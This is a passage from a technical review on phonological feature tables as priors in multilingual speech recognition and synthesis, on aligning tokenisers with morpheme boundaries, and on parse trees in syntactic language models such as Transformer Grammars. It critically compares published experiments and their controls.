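| HuBERT | 960 hours, English | 6.90% | 6.23% |
| mHuBERT-147 | 90,000 hours, 147 languages | 7.17% | 6.96% |
| XEUS | 1 million hours, 4,057 languages | 6.69% | 4.79% |
| MauBERT, features | HuBERT's, plus 788 labelled hours | 5.20% | 5.60% |
| MauBERT, phones | HuBERT's, plus 788 labelled hours | 5.04% | 5.39% |

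The labelled training clearly helped, as both versions of MauBERT have lower errors than HuBERT in both columns. The improvement probably didn't come just from training on more languages, because mHuBERT-147, which is about the same size as HuBERT and was trained on unlabelled speech in 147 languages, did worse than the English-only HuBERT. XEUS had the lowest error on the test languages, but it is much larger and was trained on all ten of them.

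Phones again did slightly better than features. The tables don't report variation across random seeds, so a difference of 0.16 or 0.21 points may be due to chance, but the results show no sign that features helped. The difference nearly disappeared when each model adapted to a new language using up to ten hours of unlabelled recordings. The best feature version then scored 4.46% on the development languages and 4.81% on the test languages, against 4.38% and 4.80% for phones.

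Both versions improved most when the neighbouring sounds could differ between recordings, as with the vowels of "bat" and "sack". In this condition, with one speaker throughout, the error on the development languages fell from 8.55% for HuBERT to 5.97% with features and 5.49% with phones. These two vowels already share a phone label, so the network can learn to ignore the neighbours without a description of the vowel.

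The feature version can also produce a first guess at the sounds of a new language. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues ran it on recordings of the language and collected the combinations of features that occurred most often. For Thai, this recovered 81% of the sound inventory, and 87% of the guesses were right. For Turkish, it recovered only 53%, and most of the sounds it missed were long consonants. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers picked the frequency cut-off that gave the best score. Such a list might still help a linguist starting work on an undescribed language.

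### Larger gains with less even comparisons

Two papers from 2026 reported larger gains from features in their recognisers. In *Multilingual Phonological Feature Recognition with Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) trained a system called PhonoQ-2.0 on English, German, Spanish and Czech, with a little over 50 hours of each. The system starts from a pretrained multilingual speech model and predicts 22 properties that the team designed. It first predicts the manner of articulation, such as stop, nasal or vowel. A gate then allows vowel properties only for vowels and a place of articulation only for consonants. The gate is a small hard prior because it rules out combinations that make no phonetic sense.

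The baseline starts from the same pretrained model, predicts phonemes and looks up their properties in a table. The researchers tested PhonoQ-2.0 and the baseline on French, Italian and Russian. They measured F1, which is high only if a system finds most instances of a property and is usually right when it reports one, and averaged it over 21 properties so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. PhonoQ-2.0 scored 73.56% and the baseline 66.90%. Its lead was 10.8 points for Italian, 5.9 for French and 3.3 for Russian.

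However, the two systems differ in much more than their targets. PhonoQ-2.0 has two extra network layers and gives more weight to rare properties in training, which should raise an average that counts all properties equally. It could train for up to 40 passes through the data, against ten for the baseline. The researchers kept the version of PhonoQ-2.0 with the best F1 score and the version of the baseline with the lowest phoneme error rate. They did not test the gate or the extra layers separately.

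The systems also had different information about timing. PhonoQ-2.0 learned from labels that mark when each phone starts and ends, and the scoring used the same kind of labels. The baseline learned only the order of the phonemes, so it could lose points for naming the right phoneme slightly too early or too late. On Spanish recordings similar to the training data, the baseline had a phoneme error rate of only 3.49% but an F1 score of 85.7%. If it gets about 96% of the phonemes right, a table lookup should get most of their properties right too. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that good phoneme recognition does not translate directly into good feature prediction, but timing and the equal weight on rare properties seem at least as likely to explain the gap.

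The advantage of PhonoQ-2.0 was also no larger on the three new languages (6.7 points) than on the four training languages (8.8 points). There is therefore no sign that whatever produced the gain helped particularly with unfamiliar languages. The three languages are "new" only in a loose sense, because both systems start from a pretrained model that had already learned to recognise phonemes in many languages.

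It is easier to work out what contributed in ArtNet, because Hu and colleagues tested some of its parts separately. They first trained a phoneme recogniser on 100 hours of English, starting from mHuBERT-147. They then froze it and used its phoneme predictions as labels. PanPhon converted each predicted phoneme into 24 feature values, and a second network learned to predict those values from the recogniser's internal vectors. At test time, the system predicts the feature values for a stretch of speech and picks the phoneme whose PanPhon values have the highest cosine similarity to them.

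On German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Polish, the full system had a phoneme error rate of 45.54%, compared with 57.33% for the plain recogniser, a relative reduction of 20.56%. But the full system also had a list of each language's phonemes and chose only from it. Hu and colleagues gave the plain recogniser the same lists in a further test, which yields four results.

| | Without the phoneme list | With the phoneme list |
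|---|---|---|
| Plain recogniser | 57.33% | 48.93% |
| With feature predictor | 54.94% | 45.54% |

The list alone lowers the plain recogniser's error by 8.40 points, and adding the feature predictor lowers it by another 3.39. Without the list, the feature predictor lowers the error by 2.39 points. The list alone therefore gives about 70% of the reported gain, and when both systems use it, the feature predictor's relative reduction is 6.9%. In Spanish, the feature predictor and the list together cut the error from 58.76% to 30.50%, but the plain recogniser with the list reached 34.27%. Spanish has only five vowels, so the list probably removes many of the finer vowel distinctions that a recogniser carries over from English.

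The plain recogniser still needs features to use the list. It replaces each phoneme it has recognised with the listed phoneme that differs from it in the fewest features. The feature table helps as a measure of similarity applied after recognition, even though the network never learned from it.

The feature predictor accounts for the remaining gain of two or three points, but the features themselves may not be responsible for all of it. The predictor is an extra trained network, and its design affects the error rate. Hu and colleagues tried three designs, and the average error without the list ranged from 54.94% for one that uses a short window of sound to 56.51% for one that uses the whole utterance. They also added a component that limits how much information reaches the predictor, and did not test the system without it.

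A scrambled control would be an easy way to settle the matter. It would give each phoneme the feature row of another, chosen at random, so that *b* might get the description of *s*. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Hernandez and colleagues report such a test.

Hu and colleagues did measure which sounds benefited. Before the system used any phoneme list, the feature predictor reduced substitution errors by 5.67% on phonemes that English has, but by only 1.62% on phonemes that it lacks. As with the earlier recogniser of Li and colleagues, much of the benefit came from familiar sounds. This is useful because 61.6% of the plain recogniser's substitution errors involved familiar phonemes that it failed to recognise in a foreign language. But it differs from the benefit we would expect from the example of [y], a sound that English lacks.

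### Feature arithmetic without a feature table

These gains may be modest because pretrained speech models already encode most of what the table contains. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models trained on unlabelled English speech. They used PanPhon to find sets of four sounds related like *b*, *p*, *d* and *t*, and checked whether the earlier arithmetic, *p* + *d* − *t* = *b*, held roughly for the models' vectors.

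The main test used recordings from 95 languages other than English. Of its 468 analogies, 68% involved at least one sound that English lacks. WavLM passed 93% of them, HuBERT 45% and wav2vec 2.0 39%. On English recordings, the figures were 92%, 94% and 61%. HuBERT's arithmetic therefore works well mainly for English, while WavLM's works about as well for other languages. WavLM was trained on more varied recordings and also learned to remove noise, but Choi and colleagues could not tell which difference between the models was responsible.

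To pass, the combined vector only had to be more similar to *b* than a randomly chosen different sound is on average. A passing vector could still be more similar to another sound than to *b*, so a recogniser that relied on this arithmetic could pick the wrong phone quite often.

Some of the structure is also present in the sound itself. Choi and colleagues ran the same test on a standard numerical summary of the sound spectrum, which involves no learning. The summary passed on 19% of the multilingual analogies when they computed it over whole recordings, but 50% when they cut out each phone first, which is slightly more than HuBERT's main result. However, its vectors were all very similar, so the margins were small and the directions were hard to use.

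WavLM's directions were much more usable. Choi and colleagues averaged its vectors for all rounded vowels and subtracted the average for all unrounded ones to get a "rounding" direction. They added this direction to the vowel in recordings of [i], the vowel of "see", and turned the result back into sound. The vowel's resonances dropped, as they do when a speaker rounds the lips. This is the change from [i] to [y] described at the start of this section, and WavLM had learned the direction without feature labels. The changes were also gradual. Adding more of the voicing direction to a consonant made voicing start progressively earlier, whereas PanPhon marks each feature only as plus or minus.

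The same paper may explain why features gave MauBERT no advantage. Choi and colleagues compared a multilingual speech model with two versions that other researchers had trained further to recognise phones. Both versions passed more analogies than the original at nearly every layer, although neither had been given the phones' features. Training on phone labels alone seems to move a network's representations towards the structure of the feature table. MauBERT's phone version is consistent with this, since it got 88.57% of features right in new languages although it was never trained to predict them.

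The researchers still needed the table to find these directions. WavLM has a direction for rounding, but nothing in the model labels it, so they needed labelled sounds and a list of which ones are rounded. A few hundred examples with the feature and a few hundred without it were enough, as long as they covered many different sounds. Directions computed from a single pair of phones, such as *b* and *p*, were only loosely similar to those computed from many sounds. For recognition, then, an explicit prior may add little to what a good pretrained model already captures about how sounds resemble each other. The prior is still needed to connect the model's vectors to symbols, including symbols that had no labelled examples. It may also help more with rare sounds, since Magoshi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Phonetic Classification through Language-Agnostic Articulatory Features*,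 found that feature vectors beat phone symbols particularly on those.

### Speaking a language with few or no recordings

A speech recogniser receives audio of a sound such as the French [y], but a synthesiser receives only a symbol for it. If the sound was missing from training, the synthesiser has to estimate it, just as the earlier model had to estimate the voice onset time of /d/. A row of phonological features gives the synthesiser information about how the sound is pronounced.

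The clearest evidence comes from *Strategies in Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Speech Synthesis* (Do, Coler and colleagues, 2023), which trained synthesisers on about ten hours of English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese or Russian, then adapted each one to six other languages with about ten minutes of speech per language. In the simplest version, a sound missing from the first language started with an untrained vector. In the second, it started with a copy of the vector for the most similar known sound, based on a table of 37 features. The third used the 37 features as input throughout.

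Do and colleagues measured how many characters an automatic recogniser got wrong when it transcribed the synthetic speech. Compared with untrained vectors, feature input significantly reduced errors in 22 of the 30 language pairs, by an average of 4.97 percentage points across those 22. Copying significantly reduced errors in 15 pairs, by an average of 3.48 points. Features also beat copying in all of the six target languages except Urdu.

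Copying uses the same feature table, so this comparison shows a benefit from giving the network the full description instead of using it once to pick a neighbour. The benefit depended a lot on the languages. From Japanese to Georgian, features cut the error by 13.82 points from 43.38%. From Finnish to Bulgarian, both methods raised the error, copying by 6.02 points and features by 2.24.

Other work extends the approach to more languages. *Language-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Low-Resource Text-to-Speech with Articulatory Features* (Lux and Vu, 2022) used articulatory features to adapt a synthesiser to a new language with 30 minutes of speech. *Meta Learning Text-to-Speech Synthesis in over 7000 Languages* (Lux, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) then trained a synthesiser on about 18,000 hours of speech in 462 languages and extended it to 6,750 more without recordings of them. The system converts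 text to phonemes and phonemes to articulatory features. It also needs a vector representing the language as a whole. For a new language, it averages the vectors of similar training languages, with similarity measured by family tree, location and phoneme inventory. The vector for Breton, for example, is an average of those for French, Dutch, Hungarian, English and Latin.

Native speakers of Breton and Aymara, two languages without training data, rated how native the speech sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for both languages, but only ten Breton speakers and nine Aymara speakers took part. An automatic test of intelligibility was of little use for Breton because the recogniser got almost every word wrong even in real recordings. We can't tell how much the phonological features contributed to these results, because Lux and colleagues did not build a version without them and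 the language vectors add several other kinds of linguistic knowledge.

Experts can also match sounds across languages without breaking them into features. *Kinship in Speech* (Pathak, Gunda and colleagues, 2025) used a common set of phone labels for Indian languages, with rules for how each language combines sounds. It reported that synthesisers trained on related languages produced intelligible speech in Sanskrit, Maithili, Kurukh and two varieties of Konkani.

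Some of the largest recent systems use neither phones nor features. In *OmniVoice*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a synthesiser on 581,000 hours of speech in more than 600 languages. Its input is ordinary text, split into the same pieces a language model uses. Across 102 languages, a recogniser got 4.00% of characters wrong in the synthetic speech, against 5.11% in real recordings. The error was below 5% even for many languages with less than ten hours of training speech. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes another system that takes ordinary text as input, and gives as one reason for this choice that new languages are easier to add when they don't each need a phoneme converter.

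OmniVoice gets some of its knowledge of language from a pretrained language model, whose weights are the starting point for its network. This had a large effect in a smaller experiment on English and Chinese, where the word error rate in one English test was 1.57% with those weights and at least 2.52% without them. Spelling also carries some of the same information as a feature table, since languages that share an alphabet tend to use the letter *b* for similar sounds. Even so, Zhu and colleagues kept an option to enter phonetic symbols for Chinese and English words that the system would otherwise mispronounce.

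These results suggest that a synthesiser can do without a feature table if it has a few hours of recordings and enough data from other languages. They are weaker evidence about languages with no recordings. Zhu and colleagues call their system "zero-shot" because it can imitate a voice that was not in its training data, but it covers only the languages in that data. A direct test would train two otherwise identical synthesisers, one on text and one on features, and compare their speech in a language that neither was trained on. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Lux and colleagues ran that comparison.

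## Wrong or coarse descriptions: phonetic labels, feature tables and word segmentation

Multilingual phone recognisers learn from far more speech than phoneticians could transcribe by ear, so most of their labels come from a program that converts written text into IPA symbols, using spelling rules or a pronouncing dictionary for each language. The program has no access to the recording. If an English dictionary lists the same *p* for "pin" and "spin", both sounds get that label, which omits the aspiration (the puff of air) in "pin".

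### Labels that come from spelling

This hardly matters for English, where aspiration doesn't distinguish words. But Mandarin uses aspiration to distinguish words such as *bà* ("father"), which begins with an unaspirated [p], and *pà* ("to fear"), which begins with an aspirated [pʰ]. Magoshi and colleagues tested whether recognisers trained on spelling-based labels in other languages could tell such sounds apart. Their Chinese task used [p], [t] and [k], each with and without aspiration.

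A second task used the Japanese nasal that can end a syllable, whose pronunciation depends on the next consonant. Speakers close their lips before a *b*, for example, but in *ringo* ("apple") they close off the mouth with the back of the tongue, as in English "sing". The recogniser had to identify which of four nasals a speaker had produced. In both tasks the written text predicts the right sound, so the researchers had reliable answers to score against.

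They trained two models on the same 3,000 hours of speech in 78 languages, which did not include Chinese or Japanese. One was POWSM, a recent design for phonetic transcription, trained from scratch. The other started from XLS-R, a network already trained on unlabelled speech in many languages, and predicted an IPA symbol and 24 PanPhon feature values for each short stretch of sound.

All the sounds in the two tasks occurred in the training labels, but some were rare. The aspirated stop made up 4.9% to 9.6% of the occurrences in each pair of stops, and the rarest nasal made up 2.6% of the nasals. The table gives the average of the accuracies for each sound, so common sounds don't count more than rare ones. Guessing would score about 50% on the Chinese task and 25% on the Japanese one.

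| Model and output | Chinese aspiration | Japanese nasals |
|---|---|---|
| POWSM, symbols at one moment | 56.7% | 48.5% |
| POWSM, symbols averaged over time | 58.3% | 49.3% |
| XLS-R, symbols at one moment | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| XLS-R, symbols averaged over time | 87.5% | 53.8% |
| XLS-R, features at one moment | 95.4% | 65.8% |
| XLS-R, features averaged over time | 50.8% | 72.6% |

POWSM labelled nearly every Chinese stop as unaspirated, so it recognised at least 98% of the unaspirated stops but only 10% to 21% of the aspirated ones. Magoshi and colleagues conclude that training on spelling-based labels in many languages is not enough for a model to handle unfamiliar contrasts.

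But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because XLS-R learned from the same labels and scored 94.5% using symbols alone. Its earlier training on unlabelled speech probably helped it separate aspirated from unaspirated sounds, so a few correct labels were enough. Learning to predict features at the same time may also have improved its symbol predictions. The experiment doesn't include XLS-R without the feature output or a model trained on corrected labels, so it doesn't show how much the labels harmed performance.

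It does show what features add within a single model. To classify a nasal, the researchers compared the model's feature values *a* with the PanPhon row *f* for each of the four candidate nasals and chose the one with the smallest total difference, Σ|aᵢ − fᵢ|. They counted only the five features that differ among the four nasals, all of which concern where the mouth closes.

The feature labels came from the same IPA symbols by table lookup, so they contained the same mistakes. But each feature had training examples from many other sounds, which helps with rare sounds. Accuracy on the rarest nasal rose from 3.1% with symbols to 38.5% with averaged features, and accuracy on [ŋ], the nasal in *ringo*, rose from 69.3% to 93.6%. But accuracy on [n], the most common nasal in training, fell from 97.9% to 71.6%. For aspiration, features improved the score by less than one point.

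The best time window differs between the two contrasts because the evidence for one lasts longer than for the other. Aspiration is a short burst of air after the closure opens. Averaging from the moment of strongest evidence to the start of the next sound dilutes the burst, and the model recognised fewer than 3% of aspirated stops this way. A nasal's place of articulation affects the sound for as long as the nasal lasts, so averaging over this kind of window collects more evidence. A correct feature table can therefore be useless if the system measures the features over the wrong window.

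These scores measure what information a model contains. A working transcription system would probably do worse, because this method used the correct transcript to locate each sound and was told in advance that the sound was, for example, one of four nasals.

### Different sounds with the same description

Even with perfect labels, a feature table may not distinguish two sounds. For this reason, Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues merged PanPhon symbols such as [e] and [ë], a variant with the tongue closer to the centre of the mouth. They also left out PanPhon's two tone features, because their labelled recordings had no tone marks. Thai, one of the languages they tested on, uses tone to distinguish words, but neither the phone labels nor the feature labels gave their models any information about tone.

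Merging two sounds into one description is harmful only if a language uses both, and it matters most if the difference between them distinguishes words. In *Generating Feature Vectors from Phonetic Transcriptions in Cross-Linguistic Data Formats*, Rubehn, Nieder and colleagues (2024) counted how often languages use both sounds. Their system of 39 features gives 8,684 sounds only 5,285 distinct descriptions, but in word lists from 2,905 language varieties, 81.8% of the varieties had no two sounds with the same description, and 97.8% had at most four such overlaps.

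Many of the remaining overlaps involved sounds that never distinguish words. In the Spanish data, the system did not distinguish [m] from [ɱ], a nasal made with the lower lip against the upper teeth. Because [ɱ] occurs only before sounds such as *f*, the context determines which of the two to expect. Rubehn and colleagues concede that their system may still miss some real contrasts. For instance, they deliberately leave tone out of their vowel descriptions, so their count doesn't include the contrasts this omission loses in a tone language.

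Even when two sounds have different descriptions, those descriptions can misrepresent how similar the sounds are. The German trilled *r* shares few features with the English *r*, so searching the feature table for the closest match would not necessarily pair them. Staib and colleagues suggest that listeners may still prefer the English *r* as a substitute if a synthesiser has never produced a trill. Rubehn and colleagues cite a similar result from dialect research, where counting feature differences measured similarity between pronunciations no better than counting changed sounds. They recommend processing feature values further before using them, which a network can do by learning how much weight to give each one.

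### Whether features mean the same thing in every language

Features can help with a new language only if they correspond to similar sounds there. Johny, Gutkin and Jansche (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Phonological Features*, tested this on ten languages from South and Southeast Asia. They trained small networks to detect one feature at a time in recordings of one language, or of one language family, and tested them on others. Their error measure is the chance that a network ranks a random sound without the feature above a random sound with it, so guessing gives an error of 50%.

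The difference between front vowels, such as [i], and back vowels, such as [o], transferred well between languages, with errors of 0.4% to 11.5%, mostly below 3%. "Delayed release", which separates sounds such as *s* and *ch* from stops, nasals and *l*, transferred even better, with errors of at most 4.1%.

The feature "anterior" did much worse. It separates consonants made at or in front of the ridge behind the upper teeth from those made further back. Although this definition is simple, error rates were 10.8% to 37.6% between languages, but only 2.5% to 9.8% within a language. Retroflex consonants, for which the tongue tip curls back, were also difficult. Networks trained on Indo-Aryan languages had error rates of 21% to 28% on Dravidian languages, although both families have these consonants.

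One reason for such failures is that languages group sounds differently. In Bengali, [pʰ] can be a variant of the phoneme /f/, whereas Johny and colleagues treat it as a possible variant of /p/ in Spanish, so the same sound could have opposite labels in the two languages. This conflict did little harm, as the error in telling /p/ from /f/ was at most 2.9% in either direction. Voicing, on which the *b* example depends, had errors of 9.2% and 11.3% between the same two languages, compared with about 1% or less within each.

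A feature can transfer well without being linguistically meaningful. The researchers included a contrast that they expected to fail: whether PHOIBLE, a database of the world's sound inventories, gives a sound any value for tongue height. This groups vowels with consonants such as *k*, yet the errors between languages never exceeded 11.7%. A feature that transfers poorly may still be right, since the networks were small and used a basic summary of the sound spectrum. A stronger model might find a cue for "anterior" that these missed.

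Skidmore and Gutkin (2020), in *Does A Priori Phonological Knowledge Improve Cross-Lingual Robustness of Phonemic Contrasts?*, tried to improve the weak features by supplying more of the feature table. Their networks were trained on five languages with audio and each sound's other features, then tested on a sixth language with audio alone. For aspiration, the average error over six test languages fell from 13.2% to 12.3% with PanPhon's features and 12.5% with PHOIBLE's, a small drop compared with the variation between runs. For vowel height, adding PanPhon's features raised the error in five languages and left it unchanged in the sixth. The extra features were mostly accurate but did little to help the networks interpret new audio.

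Linguists disagree about whether a universal feature table should exist. Many have assumed that all children are born with the same features as part of their mental capacity for language. Mielke (2008), in *The Emergence of Distinctive Features*, argues that learners instead form features from the sound patterns of their own language. On this view, languages have similar features because all speakers have similar mouths and ears, and their speech changes in similar ways over time.

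Mielke's evidence is a survey of the groups of sounds that languages treat alike, such as the back vowels that take *-lar* in Turkish. If features are innate and few, a combination of feature values should pick out nearly every such group. He collected 6,077 groups from 561 languages for his earlier dissertation. The features of *The Sound Pattern of English*, from which PanPhon's set descends, could describe 70.98% of them, and those of a later system, Unified Feature Theory, 63.71%.

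A feature table can miss a real pattern, such as one in the Dravidian language Tulu. One Tulu vowel becomes *u* if the preceding syllable contains either a consonant made with the lips or a vowel made with rounded lips. This makes physical sense because both kinds of sound involve the lips. But the older system describes lip consonants and rounded vowels with different features, so no combination of values covers exactly that group. Unified Feature Theory fixes this with a shared feature, but it describes fewer groups of sounds overall.

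Mielke suggests that speakers' lip movements overlapped with the following vowel until listeners heard it as *u*, and that learners then adopted the result as a rule. If only some of the lip sounds had triggered the change, learners would have learned a different group just as readily. He wants to keep the familiar features, but compares phonologists to ornithologists, who should expect to see known species and be ready for a new one.

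Defenders of innate features have two main replies. The first is that learning needs something to start from. A child can't notice that rounded vowels behave alike without already being able to represent rounding, so the basic categories can't all come from experience. The second is that the variety of the world's sounds is no evidence against a small universal set, because a few features can distinguish many sounds. Twenty yes-or-no features distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, sounds, and if features can also be left blank, the number is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

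Mielke's survey counts groups of sounds, not individual sounds, so the second reply doesn't answer it. A larger set of features could describe more of these groups, but a set that could describe every possible group would no longer predict which ones languages use. The first reply is about what a child must be born with, and it doesn't settle whether any existing table lists the right categories.

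The disagreement affects what a designer should do when PanPhon fails. If features are universal, the designer needs a better table, probably with more features. If they emerge separately in each language, no single table will fit them all, and PanPhon is better used as a soft prior that data from the new language can correct. For now, the results of Johny and colleagues support using it as a soft prior, because some features transferred much better than others.

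### Where to split a word

Written language raises a similar problem. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, and the model receives one vector for each token instead of the letters. The best-known method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until it has a chosen number of units, often tens of thousands. Common words usually become single tokens, and rarer words are split at points that depend only on these frequencies.

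Linguists split words into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning. "Books" consists of "book" and the plural "-s", and the Turkish *arabaları* (roughly "the cars" as an object) consists of *araba*, *-lar* and *-ı*. *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) explains why splitting words at these boundaries should help a model. Languages such as Turkish combine a modest number of common morphemes into a huge number of words, many of them rare or new. If a new word is split into known morphemes, the model can use what it has learned about each, just as the features of *b* connect it to known sounds. Splitting "books" into "boo" and "ks" hides its connection to "book".

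Many experiments seem to show that splitting words at morpheme boundaries improves results, but not all do. *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) cites 13 studies that link morpheme boundaries to better results, including one that found BERT interpreted complex words better, and several that found little or no benefit. The studies differ in their languages, models, tasks and measures, so the number on each side is weak evidence.

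It is also hard to change the boundaries without changing something else. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, list vocabulary size, the amount and type of training text, and the tokenisation method among the factors a fair comparison must control. For example, the unigram language model method matches English and Japanese morphemes better than byte-pair encoding does, but it also produces a different vocabulary, so a better score after switching methods might have nothing to do with morphemes.

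Arnett and colleagues therefore looked for a general relationship. They derived reference splits for 70 languages by comparing each word with its dictionary form. For example, comparing "launched" with "launch" gives "launch" and "-ed". They then measured how well the tokenisers of five language model families matched these splits. Recall is the share of true boundaries that a tokeniser finds, and precision is the share of its boundaries that are correct. Splitting "books" into "boo", "k" and "s" gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2. Splitting it into single letters also gives a recall of 1, but a precision of 1/4.

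They then compared these scores with the models' published results on seven tasks. Recall accounted for 2.4% of the variation in performance and precision for 0.5%. Models with better-matched boundaries tended to perform slightly worse.

This is good evidence that alignment scores are a poor guide to choosing a tokeniser, but weaker evidence that morpheme boundaries don't matter. The comparison is across existing models and languages, which differ in many other ways. None of the tokenisers matched the reference splits well, either. Average precision ranged from 0.11 to 0.23, so most of their boundaries were wrong by this measure, and the comparison can't show how a well-aligned tokeniser would perform.

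The measure itself can penalise a tokeniser for splitting words correctly, especially in languages like Turkish. The reference segmentation separates a stem from everything after it, but does not separate one suffix from the next. The linguistically correct split *araba/lar/ı* therefore gets a precision of only 1/2, while the coarser *araba/ları* gets 1.

Poelman and colleagues had the same objection to Arnett and Bergen's original version, which covered 22 languages and measured only recall. They point out that missing a boundary between suffixes may do more harm than missing one after the stem. Suffixes are short, so a misplaced join can break up two of them at once and make both hard to recognise. When they tested other tokenisers against fuller reference splits, recall was lower between suffixes than after the stem in most languages. In Hungarian words with at least three morphemes, the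 tokeniser found 71% of the boundaries after the stem and 44% of those between suffixes.

A direct test would train the same model several times with the same text, vocabulary size and amount of computation, changing only where words are split. If morpheme boundaries still made no difference, the most likely reason would be that a model trained on enough text can learn what "boo" followed by "ks" means, even though the split ignores the morpheme boundary.

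### Four faults and how to find them

A description is *false* if it attributes a property to something that doesn't have it. For example, one of PHOIBLE's three sound inventories for Javanese contains a vowel /y/ that Johny and colleagues believe came from misread notation. Whether a description is false can depend on its purpose. The symbol *p* is correct for the first phoneme of "pin" but wrong as an exact phonetic label.

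Testing on more recordings with the same labels may not expose an error in those labels. Johny and colleagues give the example of labels that wrongly class /i/ as a back vowel in one language and correctly class it as a front vowel in another. A network could learn to identify the language of each recording and reproduce the error perfectly. To find the mistake, researchers need to compare the labels with transcriptions made by ear. They can then measure how much harm it did by retraining the same model on corrected labels.

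A description is *too coarse* if it is accurate but leaves out a difference that matters. A researcher can find this fault without training a model by listing the sounds of a language that share a row in the feature table and looking for pairs of words that differ only in those sounds.

A description may also be *true of only one language*. To test for this, a network can be trained on some languages and evaluated on others, with a same-language result for comparison. For Sinhala, the error on the feature "anterior" was 2.8% when the network had trained on Sinhala, and between 10.8% and 23.0% when it had trained on one of the other nine languages. Without the 2.8% result, the feature might seem hard to detect in recordings.

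Finally, a description can be *true but irrelevant to the task*, either because the task doesn't require it or because the model gets the same information elsewhere. The scrambled control used for syntax trees also works here. For tokenisers, it would mean splitting each word into as many pieces as it has morphemes, but at arbitrary places, and training an otherwise identical model. If that model did as well as one with morpheme boundaries, the position of the boundaries would not matter for the task. This control should come after the other tests, because a false description may also do no better than a scrambled one.

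## Parse trees written into a language model's training text

The simplest way to train a syntactic language model, which produces sentences together with their parse trees, is to write the trees into its training text as extra tokens. "Cats chase mice" then becomes

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

"(S" and "S)" mark the start and end of the sentence, and "(VP" and "VP)" do the same for the verb phrase "chase mice". A parser adds such brackets to the whole training text. Like any other language model, the network learns to predict each token from the ones before it, but the brackets increase the number of tokens in this sentence from three to seven.

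If x is the sentence, y its tree and z₁ to z_T the tokens of the combined sequence, the model learns the joint probability

p(x, y) = p(z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × … × p(z_T | z₁, …, z_{T−1}).

In the example, this multiplies the probability that the sequence starts with "(S", the probability of "Cats" after "(S", the probability of "(VP" after "(S Cats", and so on. The brackets can make words easier to predict, because a verb is much more likely than a noun after "(VP". The model is not forced to use the brackets this way, so the tree acts as a soft prior.

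The probability of a sentence x is the sum of p(x, y) over all its possible trees y. "Fruit flies like a banana" has one tree in which insects enjoy a banana and another in which fruit travels through the air as a banana does. Most sentences have too many possible trees to sum over, so researchers often use only 300 that a parser produces. This sum leaves out the probability of the other trees, which makes the model's perplexity look higher than it is. Tree models also benefit from the parser's output during the test, which plain models don't use.

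### Forcing each phrase through one vector

With ordinary attention, a model can draw on every earlier word and bracket. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) imposes a hard prior on attention, so that a finished phrase can influence later words only through a single summary vector.

The training text includes every closing bracket twice to make room for the summaries. "The blue bird sings" becomes (S (NP the blue bird NP) NP) (VP sings VP) VP) S) S), where NP stands for noun phrase. The model keeps a list of the positions it may still use and adds each opening bracket or word as it arrives. At the first "NP)", the model combines the contents of the noun phrase into a summary, which replaces them on the list, and makes no prediction. At the second "NP)", it uses the updated list to predict the next token.

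| Token | Positions the model may use |
|---|---|
| (S | (S |
| (NP | (S, (NP |
| bird | (S, (NP, the, blue, bird |
| NP), first copy | (NP, the, blue, bird, NP) |
| NP), second copy | (S, summary of "the blue bird" |
| (VP | (S, summary of "the blue bird", (VP |
| sings | (S, summary of "the blue bird", (VP, sings |

The attention mask enforces the restriction. Attention computes a score sᵢⱼ for how relevant position j is to position i, and gives position j the weight exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). The mask sets the score of every forbidden position to minus infinity, so its weight is zero whatever the network learns.

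At "(VP", the model must choose between "sing" and "sings" without access to the word "bird". It can choose correctly only if the summary records that the subject is singular. Sartran and colleagues expected this bottleneck to encourage the model to form informative summaries of phrases.

### What the masks gain and lose

They compared this model with one that used the same trees with ordinary attention, and with one trained on plain text. All three had 252 million parameters (adjustable weights) and learned from about 40 million words of news. They trained 100 copies of each from different random starting weights, far more than in most studies in this area.

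They measured grammar with a collection of syntactic generalisation (SG) tests, which check whether a model's probabilities follow the patterns that grammar predicts. For example, "are" should be more likely than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

| Model | SG score | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 69.5 | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Trees, ordinary attention | 80.2 | 29.8 | 22.1 |
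| Trees, masks | 82.5 | 30.3 | 26.3 |

Writing the trees into the text raised the SG score by 10.7 points, and the masks added only another 2.3. On whole documents, perplexity with the masks was also worse than with plain text. Both tree models scored higher than Chinchilla (79.7), a plain language model with 70 billion parameters, but they used a separate parsing model to suggest trees during the test.

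Sartran and colleagues then looked at which words the masked model predicted badly. Compared with ordinary attention over the same trees, the masks lowered the log probability of the correct word by about 0.05 for common words and 0.55 for rare ones. The drop was also larger for words that had appeared in an earlier sentence but not in the current one. This makes sense for a news story, where a surname from the first sentence often reappears in the third. The masked model receives the first sentence only as one vector, which may not preserve the name. But word frequency explained only about 4% of the variation in the difference between the models, and earlier appearance about 1%, so much of the loss has other causes.

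They also gave both tree models wrong trees. One kind reversed the real structure, so that the brackets grouped "blue bird sings" as a noun phrase. Others grouped the words mechanically from the left or the right. With wrong trees, the SG score fell below the 69.5 for plain text, to between 52 and 57 with masks and between 53 and 64 without. So the gain depended on the content of the trees.

Reversed trees increased perplexity more when the model used masks. Perplexity on single sentences rose from 31.5 to 49.3 with masks, and from 30.9 to 38.5 without them. The theory of hard and soft priors predicts this difference. A model with ordinary attention can partly ignore a bad tree when it predicts the next word, though it must still use some of its capacity to predict the brackets.

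### Sixteen designs

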